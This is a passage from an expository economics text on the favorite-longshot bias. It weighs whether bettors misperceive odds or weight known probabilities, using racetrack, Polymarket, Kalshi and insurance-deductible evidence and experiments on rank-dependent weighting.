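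Separate weighting is plausible. Snowberg and Wolfers cite experiments by Colin Camerer and Teck Hua Ho, published in 1994, in which people generally did not reduce compound gambles to equivalent single-stage ones. An exacta also encourages people to think in stages, since they have to pick a winner and then a runner-up.

However, bettors could arrive at the same prices without weighting any probabilities. Someone who trusts the win odds could read the 4/1 horse as having a 20 percent chance and the 9/1 horse as having a 10 percent chance, apply Harville's formula, and also conclude that 39/1 is a fair price for the exacta. Any distortion in the win odds would then carry over to the exotic bets, whatever its cause. A taste for risk that depends on the pool could also explain the prices. Snowberg and Wolfers mention earlier evidence that exotic bets of middling risk for their pool do not attract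 a large premium, even when they would be very risky for a win bet. Odds of 39/1 are long for a win bet but ordinary for an exacta, so people who enjoy backing the longest odds on offer would not pay extra for them. This would still be a risk attitude, although no single utility function for money can describe it.

### Are the bettors mistaken?

Snowberg and Wolfers allow that what they call "misperceptions" may really be preferences, and say that their test is valid either way. In their conclusion, they add that neither "risk-love" nor "misperceptions" is a particularly accurate label. But *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of the betting site Polymarket, lists their paper among works that attribute the bias to mistaken assessments of probability.

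The test cannot settle this because the formulas include the weight a bettor gives to a chance but not the reason for that weight. In the example of the four people who backed a 49/1 horse, the exotic bets are evidence against the typical bettor being like Ana, who loves large payoffs, unless that taste changes from pool to pool. We cannot tell from these bets whether the typical bettor is like Carla, who has the odds wrong, or like Dev, who knows the odds but misjudges what the bet is worth.

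Ben, who cares about how the chances are spread, is a harder case. He should pay the same for an exacta with a 2.5 percent chance of paying 39/1 as for a horse with the same chance and odds, because both give him the same spread of results. The exotic bets suggest that the typical bettor pays less for the exacta. To explain this as a preference, we would have to suppose that bettors also care whether a chance comes in one stage or two. Some might, perhaps because they enjoy the suspense, but the betting data give no direct evidence of this.

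Snowberg and Wolfers conclude that debiasing a bettor could make their gambling much cheaper, but this helps the bettor only if their probability weights are a mistake.

In *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?*, Moskowitz and Vasudevan (2020) dispute that false beliefs cause the bias. They attribute the exotic-bet results to bettors' failure to reduce compound lotteries, and present different evidence from 36,609 American football and basketball games. People could bet on which team would win each game, at odds that depended on the teams' strength. They could also make a spread bet on whether the favorite would win by more than a set number of points, which the bookmaker chooses so that each side of the bet has about an even chance of winning.

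Moskowitz and Vasudevan found a favorite-longshot bias in bets on the winner but not in spread bets. If people overrated weak teams, they should have overpaid for those teams in both kinds of bet. Moskowitz and Vasudevan conclude that preferences probably play the larger part, and that prospect theory's probability weighting can account for the prices. Their evidence is strong against one kind of false belief, since the market's estimate of the average point difference was about right. But someone can know that a team should lose by ten points and still overestimate its chance of winning, or know its chance of winning and still misjudge what the bet is worth.

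### Parlays

A parlay is a single bet on several events that pays only if all of them happen. It is a simpler test than an exacta because each event, or leg, usually has its own price and nobody has to estimate the odds for second place. If bettors weight each leg separately and value money in proportion to its amount, the price of a parlay should equal the product of the prices of its legs.

Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, made this comparison on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. He studied parlays that combined bets on different games, whose results should be nearly independent, at times when single-contract prices closely matched the teams' actual chances. The parlays cost more than the product of their legs' prices, and the gap grew with the number of legs.

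A love of large payoffs could produce this pattern, since adding legs makes the payoff larger and less likely. A seller's markup could also produce it, and Moshrefi attributes the gap to such a markup. No seller sets the price in a racetrack pool, so exactas and trifectas are better evidence about bettors.

The popularity of parlays is also hard to explain. Whelan (2026) reports in *Compounding an Edge?* that American parlay bettors lose four times as large a share of their stakes as people who make regular bets, and combine five legs on average. These bettors might believe they can pick winners better than the market can, but Whelan shows that, to maximize expected utility, they should still bet on each leg separately if its chance of winning is below one-third, and combine at most two legs if it is between one-third and one-half. These limits hardly depend on the bettor's risk aversion.

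Bettors could still want a parlay if they have convex utility or if they overweight the probability of each leg. If a bettor treats each of five legs as 10 percent more likely than it is and multiplies the five weights, the whole parlay looks 61 percent more likely than it is.

### The buyers of exotic bets

The racetrack test also assumes that the same typical bettor sets the odds in every pool. Snowberg and Wolfers had prices but no records of who bought which bets. If all bettors had convex utility and knew the odds, but those who love risk less tended to prefer exactas, exacta bettors would demand longer odds than the typical win bettor for the same chance of winning. The exacta in the example might then pay 39/1 instead of 33/1 even though nobody distorted a probability.

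## Does the answer change when bettors differ from one another?

Snowberg and Wolfers compared two versions of a single typical bettor. Real bettors range from cautious to reckless, and they disagree about which horse is good. These differences matter because the odds depend on the bettors who are close to switching horses, who may be a small and unusual part of the crowd.

### Lining up bettors by their taste for longshots

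Chiappori and colleagues allowed risk attitudes to differ and tried to recover the whole range of attitudes from win bets, without records of individual bets. Their method assumes what economists call single crossing, which means that bettors can be ranked from most drawn to favorites to most drawn to longshots, and that the ranking is the same in every race. If one bettor prefers the riskier of two bets, so does everyone more drawn to longshots.

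Suppose the favorite in a three-horse race attracts 50 percent of the pool, the second horse 30 percent and the longshot 20 percent. If everyone stakes the same amount, the first half of the line backs the favorite, the next 30 percent the second horse, and the last 20 percent the longshot. The person at the halfway point must be indifferent between the favorite and the second horse, and the person 80 percent of the way along between the second horse and the longshot. In the next race, the same people face different odds and chances of winning. Over thousands of races, an analyst learns which trades between payout and chance the person at each place in the line would barely accept.

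Chiappori and colleagues describe these trades by the percentage the payout must rise to make up for a 1 percent fall in the chance of winning. A risk-neutral person needs a rise of 1 percent. Someone who needs less will accept a lower average return on a longshot. That percentage depends only on the odds under expected utility, and only on the chance of winning if utility is linear and the person just weights the chances. Horses at the same odds can have different chances in different races, so the two accounts make different predictions.

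The estimates come from 26,525 American races run on weekdays at urban tracks in 2001, chosen to keep the crowds similar. The table shows how much better each model fits than one in which everyone is risk-neutral. The first column of numbers is twice the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the actual winners. The second subtracts about 10 from that for each parameter.

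| Model | Gain in fit | Gain after the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility and weighted chances, bettors alike | 50.1 | 29.7 |
| Expected utility, bettors alike | 70.3 | 49.9 |
| Expected utility, bettors differ | 87.3 | 56.7 |
| Curved utility and weighted chances, bettors alike | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| Any combination of odds and chance, bettors alike | 83.3 | 73.1 |

Probability weighting without utility curvature did worst, whereas Snowberg and Wolfers found the reverse with exotic bets. The two leading models allow both, and Chiappori and colleagues attribute most of the models' success to weighting. Once a model included weighting, letting bettors differ improved it little or not at all.

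According to the study's abstract, expected utility fits "very poorly," but in the table, expected utility with differing bettors has the best raw fit and falls behind only after a penalty for extra parameters. A more serious problem is that its estimates contradict single crossing, the assumption that bettors can be ordered along a single dimension. The fitted curves get this order wrong for more than half of the bettors who are indifferent between two horses. Chiappori and colleagues suggest that expected utility may be wrong, or that bettors may differ in more than one way. If bettors do differ in several ways, a model that treats them as identical is no more reliable.

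When all bettors had to share one utility function, it implied love of risk at short odds, slight risk aversion around 6/1, and love of risk again at long odds. When bettors could differ, most of the individual curves were simpler, so the shared curve may not describe any actual bettor.

Pool shares contain little information about people who back favorites. Half of the boundary bettors were more than 82 percent of the way along the line, and none were in the first twelfth, because the favorite in a race of at most 12 horses always held at least a twelfth of the pool. Such data also cannot separate differences in taste from differences in wealth or in the other risks that people bear. The method assumes that bettors know the true chances, so a false belief shared by the whole crowd would appear as a preference.

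### Disagreement among risk-neutral bettors

Even if everyone is risk-neutral, differences in belief can create the bias, and one slightly mistaken bettor in a hundred can be enough. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial give an extreme example with two horses and no track take. The longshot has a 0.9 percent chance of winning. Ninety-nine bettors know this, and one thinks the chance is a little over 1 percent. Each stakes a dollar. The optimist backs the longshot and the others back the favorite, so the longshot holds 1 percent of the pool, and a dollar on it returns 90 cents on average.

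Longshots can be overbet even if bettors do not overestimate their chances on average. Suppose a longshot has a 10 percent chance of winning, and bettors' beliefs about that chance are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent. Each bettor backs the longshot if they think its chance is higher than its share of the pool. At a share of 10 percent, half of the bettors would back it, so its share rises. It settles at 16.7 percent, because 16.7 percent of bettors believe the chance is higher than that. A dollar bet on the longshot then returns 60 cents on average, and a dollar bet on the favorite returns $1.08.

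The average belief in this market is correct, and nobody loves risk or misweights a probability. But an analyst who treated the market as one typical bettor with linear utility would conclude that this bettor gives a 10 percent chance a weight of 16.7 percent. Prelec's weighting function gives that weight when α is about 0.70, close to the 0.65 that he plots.

Ali proposed a model of this kind in 1977, assuming that the median bettor's belief is correct. If a horse's true chance is below one-half and half of the crowd overestimates it, too many people will want to back the horse at a fair price. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial prove that a much weaker assumption is enough, namely that some minimum share of bettors would prefer each horse at fair prices. Any horse whose chance is well below that minimum must then be overpriced.

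*Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) reaches a similar result for markets where people with limited money trade contracts on an event. Good news about the event raises the contract's price, so each optimist's budget buys fewer contracts. To balance the market, some people who used to bet against the event have to switch sides. A more skeptical person now sets the price, so it rises less than the news warrants. The effect is larger when people disagreed more to begin with.

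Gandhi and Serrano-Padial fitted their model to 176,652 North American races from 2003 to 2006. The best version had two types of bettors. About 72 percent had nearly correct beliefs, and the other 28 percent had widely scattered beliefs. The model could produce the observed prices with only about 5 percent of bettors preferring extreme longshots to an average bet. Adding a third type barely improved the fit, and estimated risk aversion was close to zero when the model allowed for it. Models based on preferences fitted less well, even when risk attitudes could vary.

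They also compared maiden races, for horses that have never raced, with other races at the same tracks on the same days. The favorite-longshot bias was much stronger in maiden races. In the fitted model, the mix of the two types of bettor was the same in both kinds of race, but beliefs varied more in maiden races, where bettors had less information. A fixed taste for large payoffs, or a fixed way of weighting known odds, should not change from one race to the next, but a shared mistake could. Bettors who know little about the horses might all treat them as more alike than they are, and so overrate the longshots. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against stable preferences as the explanation than it is evidence that bettors disagree rather than share a mistake.

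This study and the one by Chiappori and colleagues share an author, Amit Gandhi, and both used records from the same handicappers' website. Chiappori and colleagues assume that everybody knows the odds, while the main model in this study assumes that everybody is risk-neutral. Each model fits win bets well under its own assumption, but win bets alone can't test either assumption.

### Private tips and insiders

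Bettors can also reasonably disagree if they have different information. Suppose two horses look evenly matched, and each bettor receives a private tip that is right 60 percent of the time. Everyone is risk-neutral, bets on the horse their tip favors, and sees the final odds only after betting closes.

If 20 people each bet on the horse their own tip favors, and 12 choose the same horse, that horse holds 60 percent of the pool. Each tip is right 60 percent of the time, so a tip for the horse multiplies its odds of winning by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a tip against it divides them by 1.5. With four more tips for it than against it, its odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which is an 84 percent chance of winning. The other horse holds 40 percent of the pool but has a 16 percent chance, so a dollar bet on it returns about 41 cents on average. Its backers would have switched if they had known the others'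 tips.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2008) explain the bias this way in *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?*. Their explanation works only if bettors cannot react when the final odds surprise them. In *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions* (2010), they show that the direction of the bias depends on how much private information there is relative to noise. In the example, a 6–4 split among 10 bettors implies a 69 percent chance for the horse with 60 percent of the pool. A 3–2 split among five implies exactly 60 percent, so there is no bias. A lone bettor puts 100 percent of the pool on a horse with a 60 percent chance, which reverses the bias.

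There is evidence that some bettors do have such information. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, tracked the odds in Japan's central races from 2004 to 2023 at roughly five-minute intervals. Nearly half of the money arrived in the last five minutes. Horses whose odds shortened in that time earned higher returns than other horses with the same final odds, while earlier movements did not predict returns. If the odds reflected only a typical bettor's probability weighting or love of risk, horses with the same final odds would return about the same, whatever their odds had been five minutes before.

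Allowing for these late movements reduced the ordinary slope of the bias by over a quarter, so late information probably explains part of the bias but not all of it. Hanyu and colleagues also simulated a market in which bettors had private information and no distorted preferences. Its odds and returns resembled those that earlier studies had attributed to preferences.

Bookmakers face a different problem, because they set the odds in advance and lose money when someone knows more than they do. In papers from 1991 and 1992, the economist Hyun Song Shin argued that bookmakers protect themselves by shortening the odds on longshots. Suppose that ordinary customers stake $98 on each race, in proportion to the horses' true chances, and insiders stake $2 on the horse that is going to win. Over 100 races, a horse with a 1 percent chance attracts $98 from ordinary customers and $2 from insiders, all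 of it in the one race the horse wins. The winning bets in that race total $2.98, made up of 98 cents from ordinary customers and the insiders' $2. To break even, the bookmaker can pay only about $34 per dollar bet, compared with a fair payout of $100. On a horse with a 45 percent chance, insiders place only a small share of the winning bets, so the bookmaker can pay $2.17, close to the fair $2.22.

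Shin's bookmaker is a monopolist with more room to set prices, but cuts the odds on longshots for the same reason. This could explain some of the bias in Britain, where ordinary bettors may understand exactly what they are buying. It cannot explain the bias in American pools, because the track takes a fixed share of the money whichever horse wins.

### Do the tracks' forecasts mislead people?

American bettors can also base their beliefs on the morning-line odds. Green and colleagues show that the bias can arise just because some bettors trust these forecasts, even if nobody enjoys risk or overweights small chances.

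The morning line overrated longshots even more than the crowd did, which is hard to explain if the people who write it merely copied the crowd's habits. They say they are trying to predict the final odds, so if the crowd overbet longshots for reasons unrelated to the morning line, a good forecast would reflect that overbetting without exaggerating it.

Better-informed bettors do not fully correct the error. According to *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018), an earlier version of the study, people who bet away from the track, often through websites, get a rebate on their stakes whether they win or lose. Many of them bet just before the window closes and are thought to use algorithms trained on past races. The rebate offsets only part of the track's take, so they gain from backing underbet favorites only while the average return plus the rebate exceeds the stake. If the rebate is 10 cents per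 dollar, they have no reason to keep betting once favorites return less than 90 cents on average.

The bias is also worst at tracks with inaccurate forecasts, so false beliefs probably cause some of it. A mix of credulous and informed bettors would resemble the two types of bettor that Gandhi and Serrano-Padial estimated.

### Evidence from Polymarket

In prediction markets, everyone sees the price before buying, and there is no morning line or pool. A 5-cent contract that pays $1 is a longshot. On some platforms, researchers can also follow individual accounts, which they cannot do with racetrack records.

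The largest study is *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, in which Marcos Cardozo and José Ignacio Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until the outcome was known. When they pooled all the money, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8 cents.

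The loss on longshots is uncertain, however, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 47 percent to a gain of 8 percent. It also depends on how one averages the returns. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as the 2024 presidential election, which had a separate contract for each candidate. Longshots lost 6.3 percent when each contract counted equally but gained 4.1 percent when each event did. Longshots had worse returns in events with many contracts than in events with few, and people spent the most on longshots in events where the returns were poor.

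The results also differed by subject, as these average returns on purchases below 10 cents show.

| Subject | Each contract counts equally | All money pooled |
|---|---|---|
| All | −6.30% | −19.35% |
| Politics | −16.34% | −46.15% |
| Crypto | −14.84% | −12.63% |
| Finance | −2.62% | −72.40% |
| Weather | −25.15% | +24.74% |
| Sports | +2.43% | +18.11% |

In sports, the confidence intervals include zero for both figures, so the safest reading is that there is no sign of the usual bias.

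If the bias came from a general tendency to overweight small chances, it should appear in sports too, and it should be large for very cheap contracts. It was not large for those contracts, which cost 1.17 cents on average and paid out about 0.94 percent of the time. With linear utility, someone who followed Prelec's function would pay about 1.5 cents for such a contract at the α that Snowberg and Wolfers estimated, and 6.6 cents at an α of 0.65. The largest gaps between prices and outcomes were in the middle of the price range. Contracts priced just above 35 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those just above 60 cents paid out about 7 points more often.

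Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also looked for people with a lasting taste for longshots. Each month, they selected the tenth of accounts whose spending on longshots over the past six months most exceeded what their other trading would predict. These accounts made 26.6 percent of the next month's longshot purchases. Six months later, 30 percent of those that could still be classified were in the top tenth again, three times the share expected by chance. But the selected accounts lost 21.96 percent on their longshots, only slightly more than the 20.33 percent that other people lost.

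The study treats this as evidence against an account in which a distinct group with unusual preferences sustains the bias. I would expect similar losses under such an account, though,

 because everyone who buys the same contract at the same price gets the same payout. A taste for longshots would make people buy more of them, without making each purchase worse. The persistence shows that some people reliably seek out longshots. It does not show whether they enjoy them or keep overrating them.

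The two least experienced fifths of accounts lost 38 and 44 percent on longshots, while the other three lost between 21 and 24 percent. Some of the loss may therefore come from mistakes that people learn to avoid or that lead them to quit. But the most experienced traders still lost about 22 percent, so beginners' mistakes don't explain all of it.

Disagreement among bettors fits these findings fairly well. If the people most optimistic about each contract set its price, the size of the bias can vary by subject, and occasional buyers can lose as much as habitual ones. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe did not test this account, and it is flexible enough to fit many patterns.

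### Evidence from Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found a much stronger bias on Kalshi. They used 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and recorded each day's last price, up to 10 days before a market closed. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average, while buyers of those above 50 cents earned small gains. The bias appeared in both small and large markets by trading volume, and in both small and large transactions.

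Kalshi's records also show who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). Makers lost 9.6 percent per contract on average, and takers lost 31.5 percent. Bürgi and colleagues attribute the difference to disagreement among traders. Someone strongly convinced that a contract is cheap will pay the posted price rather than risk missing the trade, so takers hold more extreme beliefs and make larger mistakes.

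But makers also lost money on cheap contracts, and disagreement alone did not reproduce this. The model matched the data once Bürgi and colleagues added the assumption that all traders slightly overestimate small chances. They describe this as a mistaken belief, but the same numbers could also describe traders who know the odds but give small chances extra weight.

A preference for betting that something will happen may also contribute. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no." The people who post offers profit from this, which helps cover their losses to better-informed traders. In such markets, "yes" is usually the longshot, so a preference for "yes" could look like a preference for long odds.

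### What a price reveals about one person

Even the average belief of a crowd is hard to recover from a price. Bürgi and colleagues describe a result that Charles Manski published in 2006. Suppose risk-neutral traders with equal budgets spend everything on the side they prefer, and a "yes" contract costs 10 cents. Then 10 percent of the money is on "yes," from people who believe the chance is above 10 percent, and the rest is on "no," from people who believe it is below. If the first group believes the chance is barely above 10 percent and the second believes it is zero, the average belief is 1 percent. If the first group is certain of "yes" and the second believes the chance is just under 10 percent, the average is 19 percent. Any average in between is also consistent with the price.

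Assuming a particular risk attitude can remove this ambiguity. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) shows that when traders share a utility function, prices always equal their average belief only if that function is logarithmic. An analyst therefore can't learn either beliefs or preferences from prices without assuming something about the other.

The difficulty remains when only two people bet with each other. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (Nash, 2018) considers people whose estimates are right on average but vary between occasions. If an event has a 10 percent chance, a seller who estimates 5 percent will offer a payout of $20 per dollar, and one who estimates 15 percent will offer $6.67. The average payout is $13.33, but the fair payout is $10. To break even, sellers must therefore offer shorter odds on unlikely events than their average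 estimate suggests, which produces a favorite-longshot bias without any distortion in the estimates.

A price gives at most a bound on how much any one trader values a contract. Someone who buys at 10 cents values the contract at 10 cents or more, and someone who bets against it values it at 10 cents or less. That value combines what the person believes, how they weight the chance, and how much they enjoy the prize. In the market where beliefs ran from 0 to 20 percent, a system that inferred each bettor's preferences from the price would attribute the same distortion to all of them, including the five-sixths who had backed the favorite. Records of one person's trades over time would show whether that person keeps buying longshots, but to find out why, an observer would also need to know how likely the person thought those longshots were to win.

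## Can a wrong belief be told from a weighting of known odds?

Insurers' records show which policy each customer chose, so researchers do not have to infer one person's attitudes from a crowd's prices. But the records do not show what the customer believed. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difficulty with people who act as if an event with a 3 percent chance of happening had a 7 percent chance. If an experimenter has told them the chance is 3 percent, they must be giving a known chance extra weight rather than holding a false belief. Outside the laboratory, nobody has told them the chance, so they may simply believe it is 7 percent.

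The difference matters in practice because only someone with a false belief, like Carla at the track, would choose differently after learning the true chance.

### What deductible choices show

The same economists encountered this problem in real data. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues studied 4,170 American households that first bought both car and home insurance from one company in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose two deductibles for the car and one for the home. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays, and a higher one meant a lower premium. The researchers estimated each household's chance of making a claim from the company's records of past claims.

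Households paid more for low deductibles than their chances of a claim justified. They acted as if a 2 percent chance of a claim were 8 percent, a 5 percent chance 11 percent, and a 10 percent chance 16 percent. At a 5 percent chance, lowering a deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves a household $25 on average. A household with linear utility that weights that chance at 0.11 would pay up to $55 for the lower deductible.

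A downward bend in utility could also explain a payment of $55, but the company offered more than two deductibles, which helps separate the explanations. A person with linear utility would pay exactly twice as much to go from $1,000 to $500 as to go from $500 to $250, whatever weight they give the loss. A person with curved utility would pay more than twice as much, because each dollar of risk is harder to bear as the total risk grows. Using this difference, Barseghyan and colleagues found that distorted probabilities generally affected choices more than curvature did.

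They could not tell whether the distortion was a weighting or a false belief, and more records of the same kind would not have helped. Let p be the chance of a loss. A customer may wrongly believe that the chance is b(p), or may know the chance and give it a weight w(p). In both cases, a policy is worth

q × u(wealth after a loss) + (1 − q) × u(wealth without a loss),

where q is b(p) for the first customer and w(p) for the second. If b and w are the same function, the two customers value every policy equally and always choose alike, whatever the premiums, the deductibles or the shape of u. The same is true of win bets, since a horse either wins or does not.

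A customer might also believe that a 3 percent chance is 5 percent and then give that 5 percent a weight of 0.07. Barseghyan and colleagues point out in their 2018 survey that a curve estimated from choices would then combine the two distortions.

The survey also describes a 2015 online experiment in which people were told the chance of a claim, then chose from deductibles and prices that closely matched the company's. They overweighted that chance even more than the real customers had, so weighting can produce the pattern without any false belief. This does not prove that the customers knew their risks, because they might have weighted chances as heavily as the people in the experiment while underestimating the chance of a claim.

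### A test with two deductibles

Barseghyan and colleagues propose a way to tell a wrong belief from a weighting of known odds when more than one event can happen. Under rank-dependent weighting, the larger of two possible losses gets its full weight, and the smaller gets only what it adds to the weight of their combined chance. A false belief doesn't depend on which loss is larger, so someone who overestimates the risk of a car accident does so whether an accident would cost more or less than a burglary.

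So the test needs choices that can change the order of the losses, such as choices of deductible. Suppose a household has a 5 percent chance of a car claim and a 5 percent chance of a home claim, and ignores the chance that both happen. Under a false belief like the one that would fit the insurance estimates, each claim gets a weight of 0.11. Under rank-dependent weighting, the claim with the higher deductible gets 0.11, and the other gets only 0.16 − 0.11, or 0.05.

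Suppose the household has already chosen its home deductible, and the company will take $20 off the car premium for raising the car deductible from $250 to $500, and another $40 for raising it from $500 to $1,000. A household with linear utility and the false belief expects the first increase to cost it $27.50 (0.11 × $250) and the second to cost $55 (0.11 × $500). Each amount is more than the discount, so the household keeps the $250 deductible.

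A household with rank-dependent weights and a $500 home deductible accepts the first step, which it treats as costing only $12.50 (0.05 × $250) because the car claim is still the smaller loss. Beyond $500 the car claim becomes the larger loss, so the household treats the second step as costing $55 and refuses it. Repeating the calculation for other home deductibles gives these choices.

| Home deductible | Car deductible chosen under a false belief | Car deductible chosen under rank-dependent weighting |
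|---|---|---|
| $250 | $250 | $250 |
| $500 | $250 | $500 |
| $1,000 | $250 | $1,000 |

Unlike a false belief, rank-dependent weighting pulls the two deductibles closer together, because the usual weighting curves give two small probabilities less weight combined than the sum of their separate weights. If weights were proportional to probabilities, rank would make no difference.

Barseghyan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data. They created 5,000 customers with two policies each, four possible deductibles, and an average loss probability of 9.1 percent on each policy. In one simulation the customers had false beliefs, and in the other they had rank-dependent weights based on the same curve. They adjusted utility curvature so that the average customer was about equally cautious in both. The correlation between a customer's two deductibles was 0.05 under false beliefs and 0.70 under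 rank-dependent weighting.

They then tried to explain the second set of choices with false beliefs, varying the belief curve, the curvature of utility and the amount of random error. The best-fitting version produced a correlation of only 0.03.

These simulated customers all had the same preferences, so only rank could closely link one deductible to the other. Real customers differ, and a cautious person may choose low deductibles on every policy, as may a pessimist who overestimates every risk. According to Barseghyan and colleagues' survey, real households' deductibles are correlated across types of coverage. A correlation alone is therefore weak evidence for rank dependence. An unusual number of exactly equal deductibles would be better evidence, but some customers might choose $500 twice just because it is easy.

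The test also requires households to consider their policies together, but the estimates from the 4,170 households assumed that they chose each deductible separately. If they did, every choice involves a single possible loss, and the two explanations are again indistinguishable. The 2018 survey still presented the two-policy test as a proposal for future research.

### Do weights really depend on rank?

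The most serious objection is that people may weight known odds without regard to rank. Bernheim and Sprenger measured the effect of rank in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019 working paper, final version 2020). They offered people a lottery with a 40 percent chance of $30, a 30 percent chance of $24 and a 30 percent chance of $18. They raised the $24 prize to $29 and found how far the $18 prize could fall before people preferred the original lottery. Then they repeated the task with $23 in place of $30, which made $24 the best prize instead of the second best. People could see the chances, which were the same in both tasks.

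If weights depend on rank, an increase in the $24 prize should be worth more when that prize is the best one. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people should accept a cut of $3.22 in the lowest prize in exchange for the increase when the remaining prize is $23, but only $1.67 when the remaining prize is $30. For small changes, the percentage difference between the two cuts measures how much the weight on the $24 prize changes with its rank, without assuming a formula for utility or weighting.

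The experiment used several values for the changing prize and three sets of chances. The table gives the average cuts for 143 people, after Bernheim and Sprenger excluded 10 who switched back and forth within a task. The last two columns are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The predictions come from the same people's choices among simpler gambles.

| Chances of the changing prize, $24 and $18 | Cut accepted when $24 is best | Cut accepted when $24 is second | Predicted change | Actual change |
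|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $9.02 | $9.28 | −23 | +3 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | $4.31 | $4.34 | −47 | +1 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $2.63 | $2.56 | −35 | −3 |

None of the actual changes differed reliably from zero. Yet these people did weight probabilities when they priced gambles with a single $25 prize, overvaluing small chances and undervaluing large ones, much as people had in earlier experiments.

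Someone who knows the odds but gives each chance a fixed weight, whatever its rank, behaves in the way the deductible test attributes to a false belief. Suppose a customer gives the two possible losses weights of 0.11 each and the absence of a loss a weight of 0.70. Dividing all three weights by their sum, 0.92, does not change which policy looks best. The results, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.76, add up to 1, so they could equally be the beliefs of someone who has the odds wrong. No choice of deductibles can tell these two customers apart as long as the two losses remain separate outcomes with fixed weights.

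### The dispute over the experiment

*A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020) argued in reply that participants' choices reflected rules of thumb rather than preferences. For example, people might have ignored the changing prize because it was the same in both lotteries, in which case its rank could not have affected their choices. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated this objection and run a second experiment in which the lotteries had no prize in common. They had again found no sign of rank dependence.

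Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, ran seven new versions of the experiment with about 90 to 110 people in each. Participants saw the chances as pictures and drew from each lottery 18 times to get a feel for the odds. Most versions replaced hundreds of listed choices with nine decisions, and some multiplied the prizes by four or sixteen, although the largest prizes were hypothetical. Every version included tasks without a common prize. Across all seven, the average cut changed by no more than about 3 percent with rank.

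Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, argues that the payoff changes in those tests were too small for people to consider carefully. The measurement also requires utility to be nearly linear over those changes. He cites a 2007 experiment by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg, which used changes of at least €20 and mostly supported rank dependence, though some weights shifted even when ranks stayed the same.

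Small changes cannot be the whole explanation. In one of the 2022 versions, which raised a prize by $20 with a one-in-twenty chance of real payment, people accepted a cut about 15 log points larger when the raised prize was second best. Rank dependence with the usual weighting curve predicts the opposite shift. But the observed shift comes from only 89 people, and the other versions showed no consistent shift.

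Wakker also argues that weights that ignore rank, which already overvalue a ticket with two similar prizes, give absurd values when there are many. He imagines a lottery with a 1 percent chance of each of 99 prizes, all slightly above 1, and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the 99 weights add up to about 5.5. With their curved utility, the lottery is worth 6.9, which nobody would pay, since no prize is much larger than 1. The example shows that fixed weights cannot be a general theory of choice, but it does not show that weights shift with rank in lotteries with three outcomes or in a choice between two deductibles.

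Bernheim and Sprenger do not believe that people make such errors either. In another experiment, they split one of a gamble's two possible prizes into two slightly different prizes. Under fixed weights, this should make the gamble more attractive, but people valued it much less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people prefer gambles with fewer outcomes because such gambles are easier to understand.

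Wakker (2024) disputes a further reply that Bernheim and Sprenger published in 2023. Both sides accept that people overweight small stated chances in simple gambles, but they disagree about gambles with three or more outcomes, which is where the deductible test applies.

If people do prefer fewer outcomes, the deductible test can also produce the opposite error. Customers with false beliefs might choose equal deductibles for simplicity, since these leave only one possible size of loss, and so appear to have rank-dependent weights. Researchers could avoid this by comparing only unequal deductibles and checking whether customers will pay more to lower the car deductible when it is well above the home deductible than when it is well below it.

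Such a shift would be evidence that a false belief is not the only cause. It would not establish probability weighting, because Barseghyan and colleagues show that one form of loss aversion, in which people compare each outcome with the outcomes they expected, changes the weights in the same way. If there were no shift, customers could have either false beliefs or fixed weights.

### Asking people what they believe

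Asking people for their probabilities is more direct. An insurer could ask its customers for the percent chance that they will make a collision claim in the next year. If a customer's true chance is 3 percent but they act as if it were 7, an answer of 7 points to a false belief, and an answer of 3 points to weighting. An answer of 5 suggests some of each. This method works even when there is only one possible loss, and it does not depend on whether weights change with rank.

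According to the survey by Barseghyan and colleagues, people are willing and able to answer such questions, and their answers about matters relevant to their own lives are internally consistent. The answers also vary with people's characteristics in much the same way as actual outcomes do. Economists have used these answers to study decisions about retirement, contraception and schooling. Barseghyan and colleagues recommend combining them with records of insurance and betting choices.

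Nobody can check, however, that a stated probability is what the person really believes, and an inaccurate answer may still be sincere. Paying people for accurate forecasts does not fully solve this problem, because the payment is itself a gamble, and people who weight probabilities may change their answers in response.

Bettors' beliefs about longshots are also hard to measure precisely. Bettors act as if a 100/1 horse, which has about a 0.4 percent chance of winning, had a chance close to 1 percent. A bettor who answers in whole percentages will say 0 or 1, which is too coarse to show whether they have the odds wrong, and an answer of 0 would make the bet inexplicable. Questions about frequencies, such as how many wins to expect in 1,000 races, would allow finer answers, but the bettor may not have so exact a belief.

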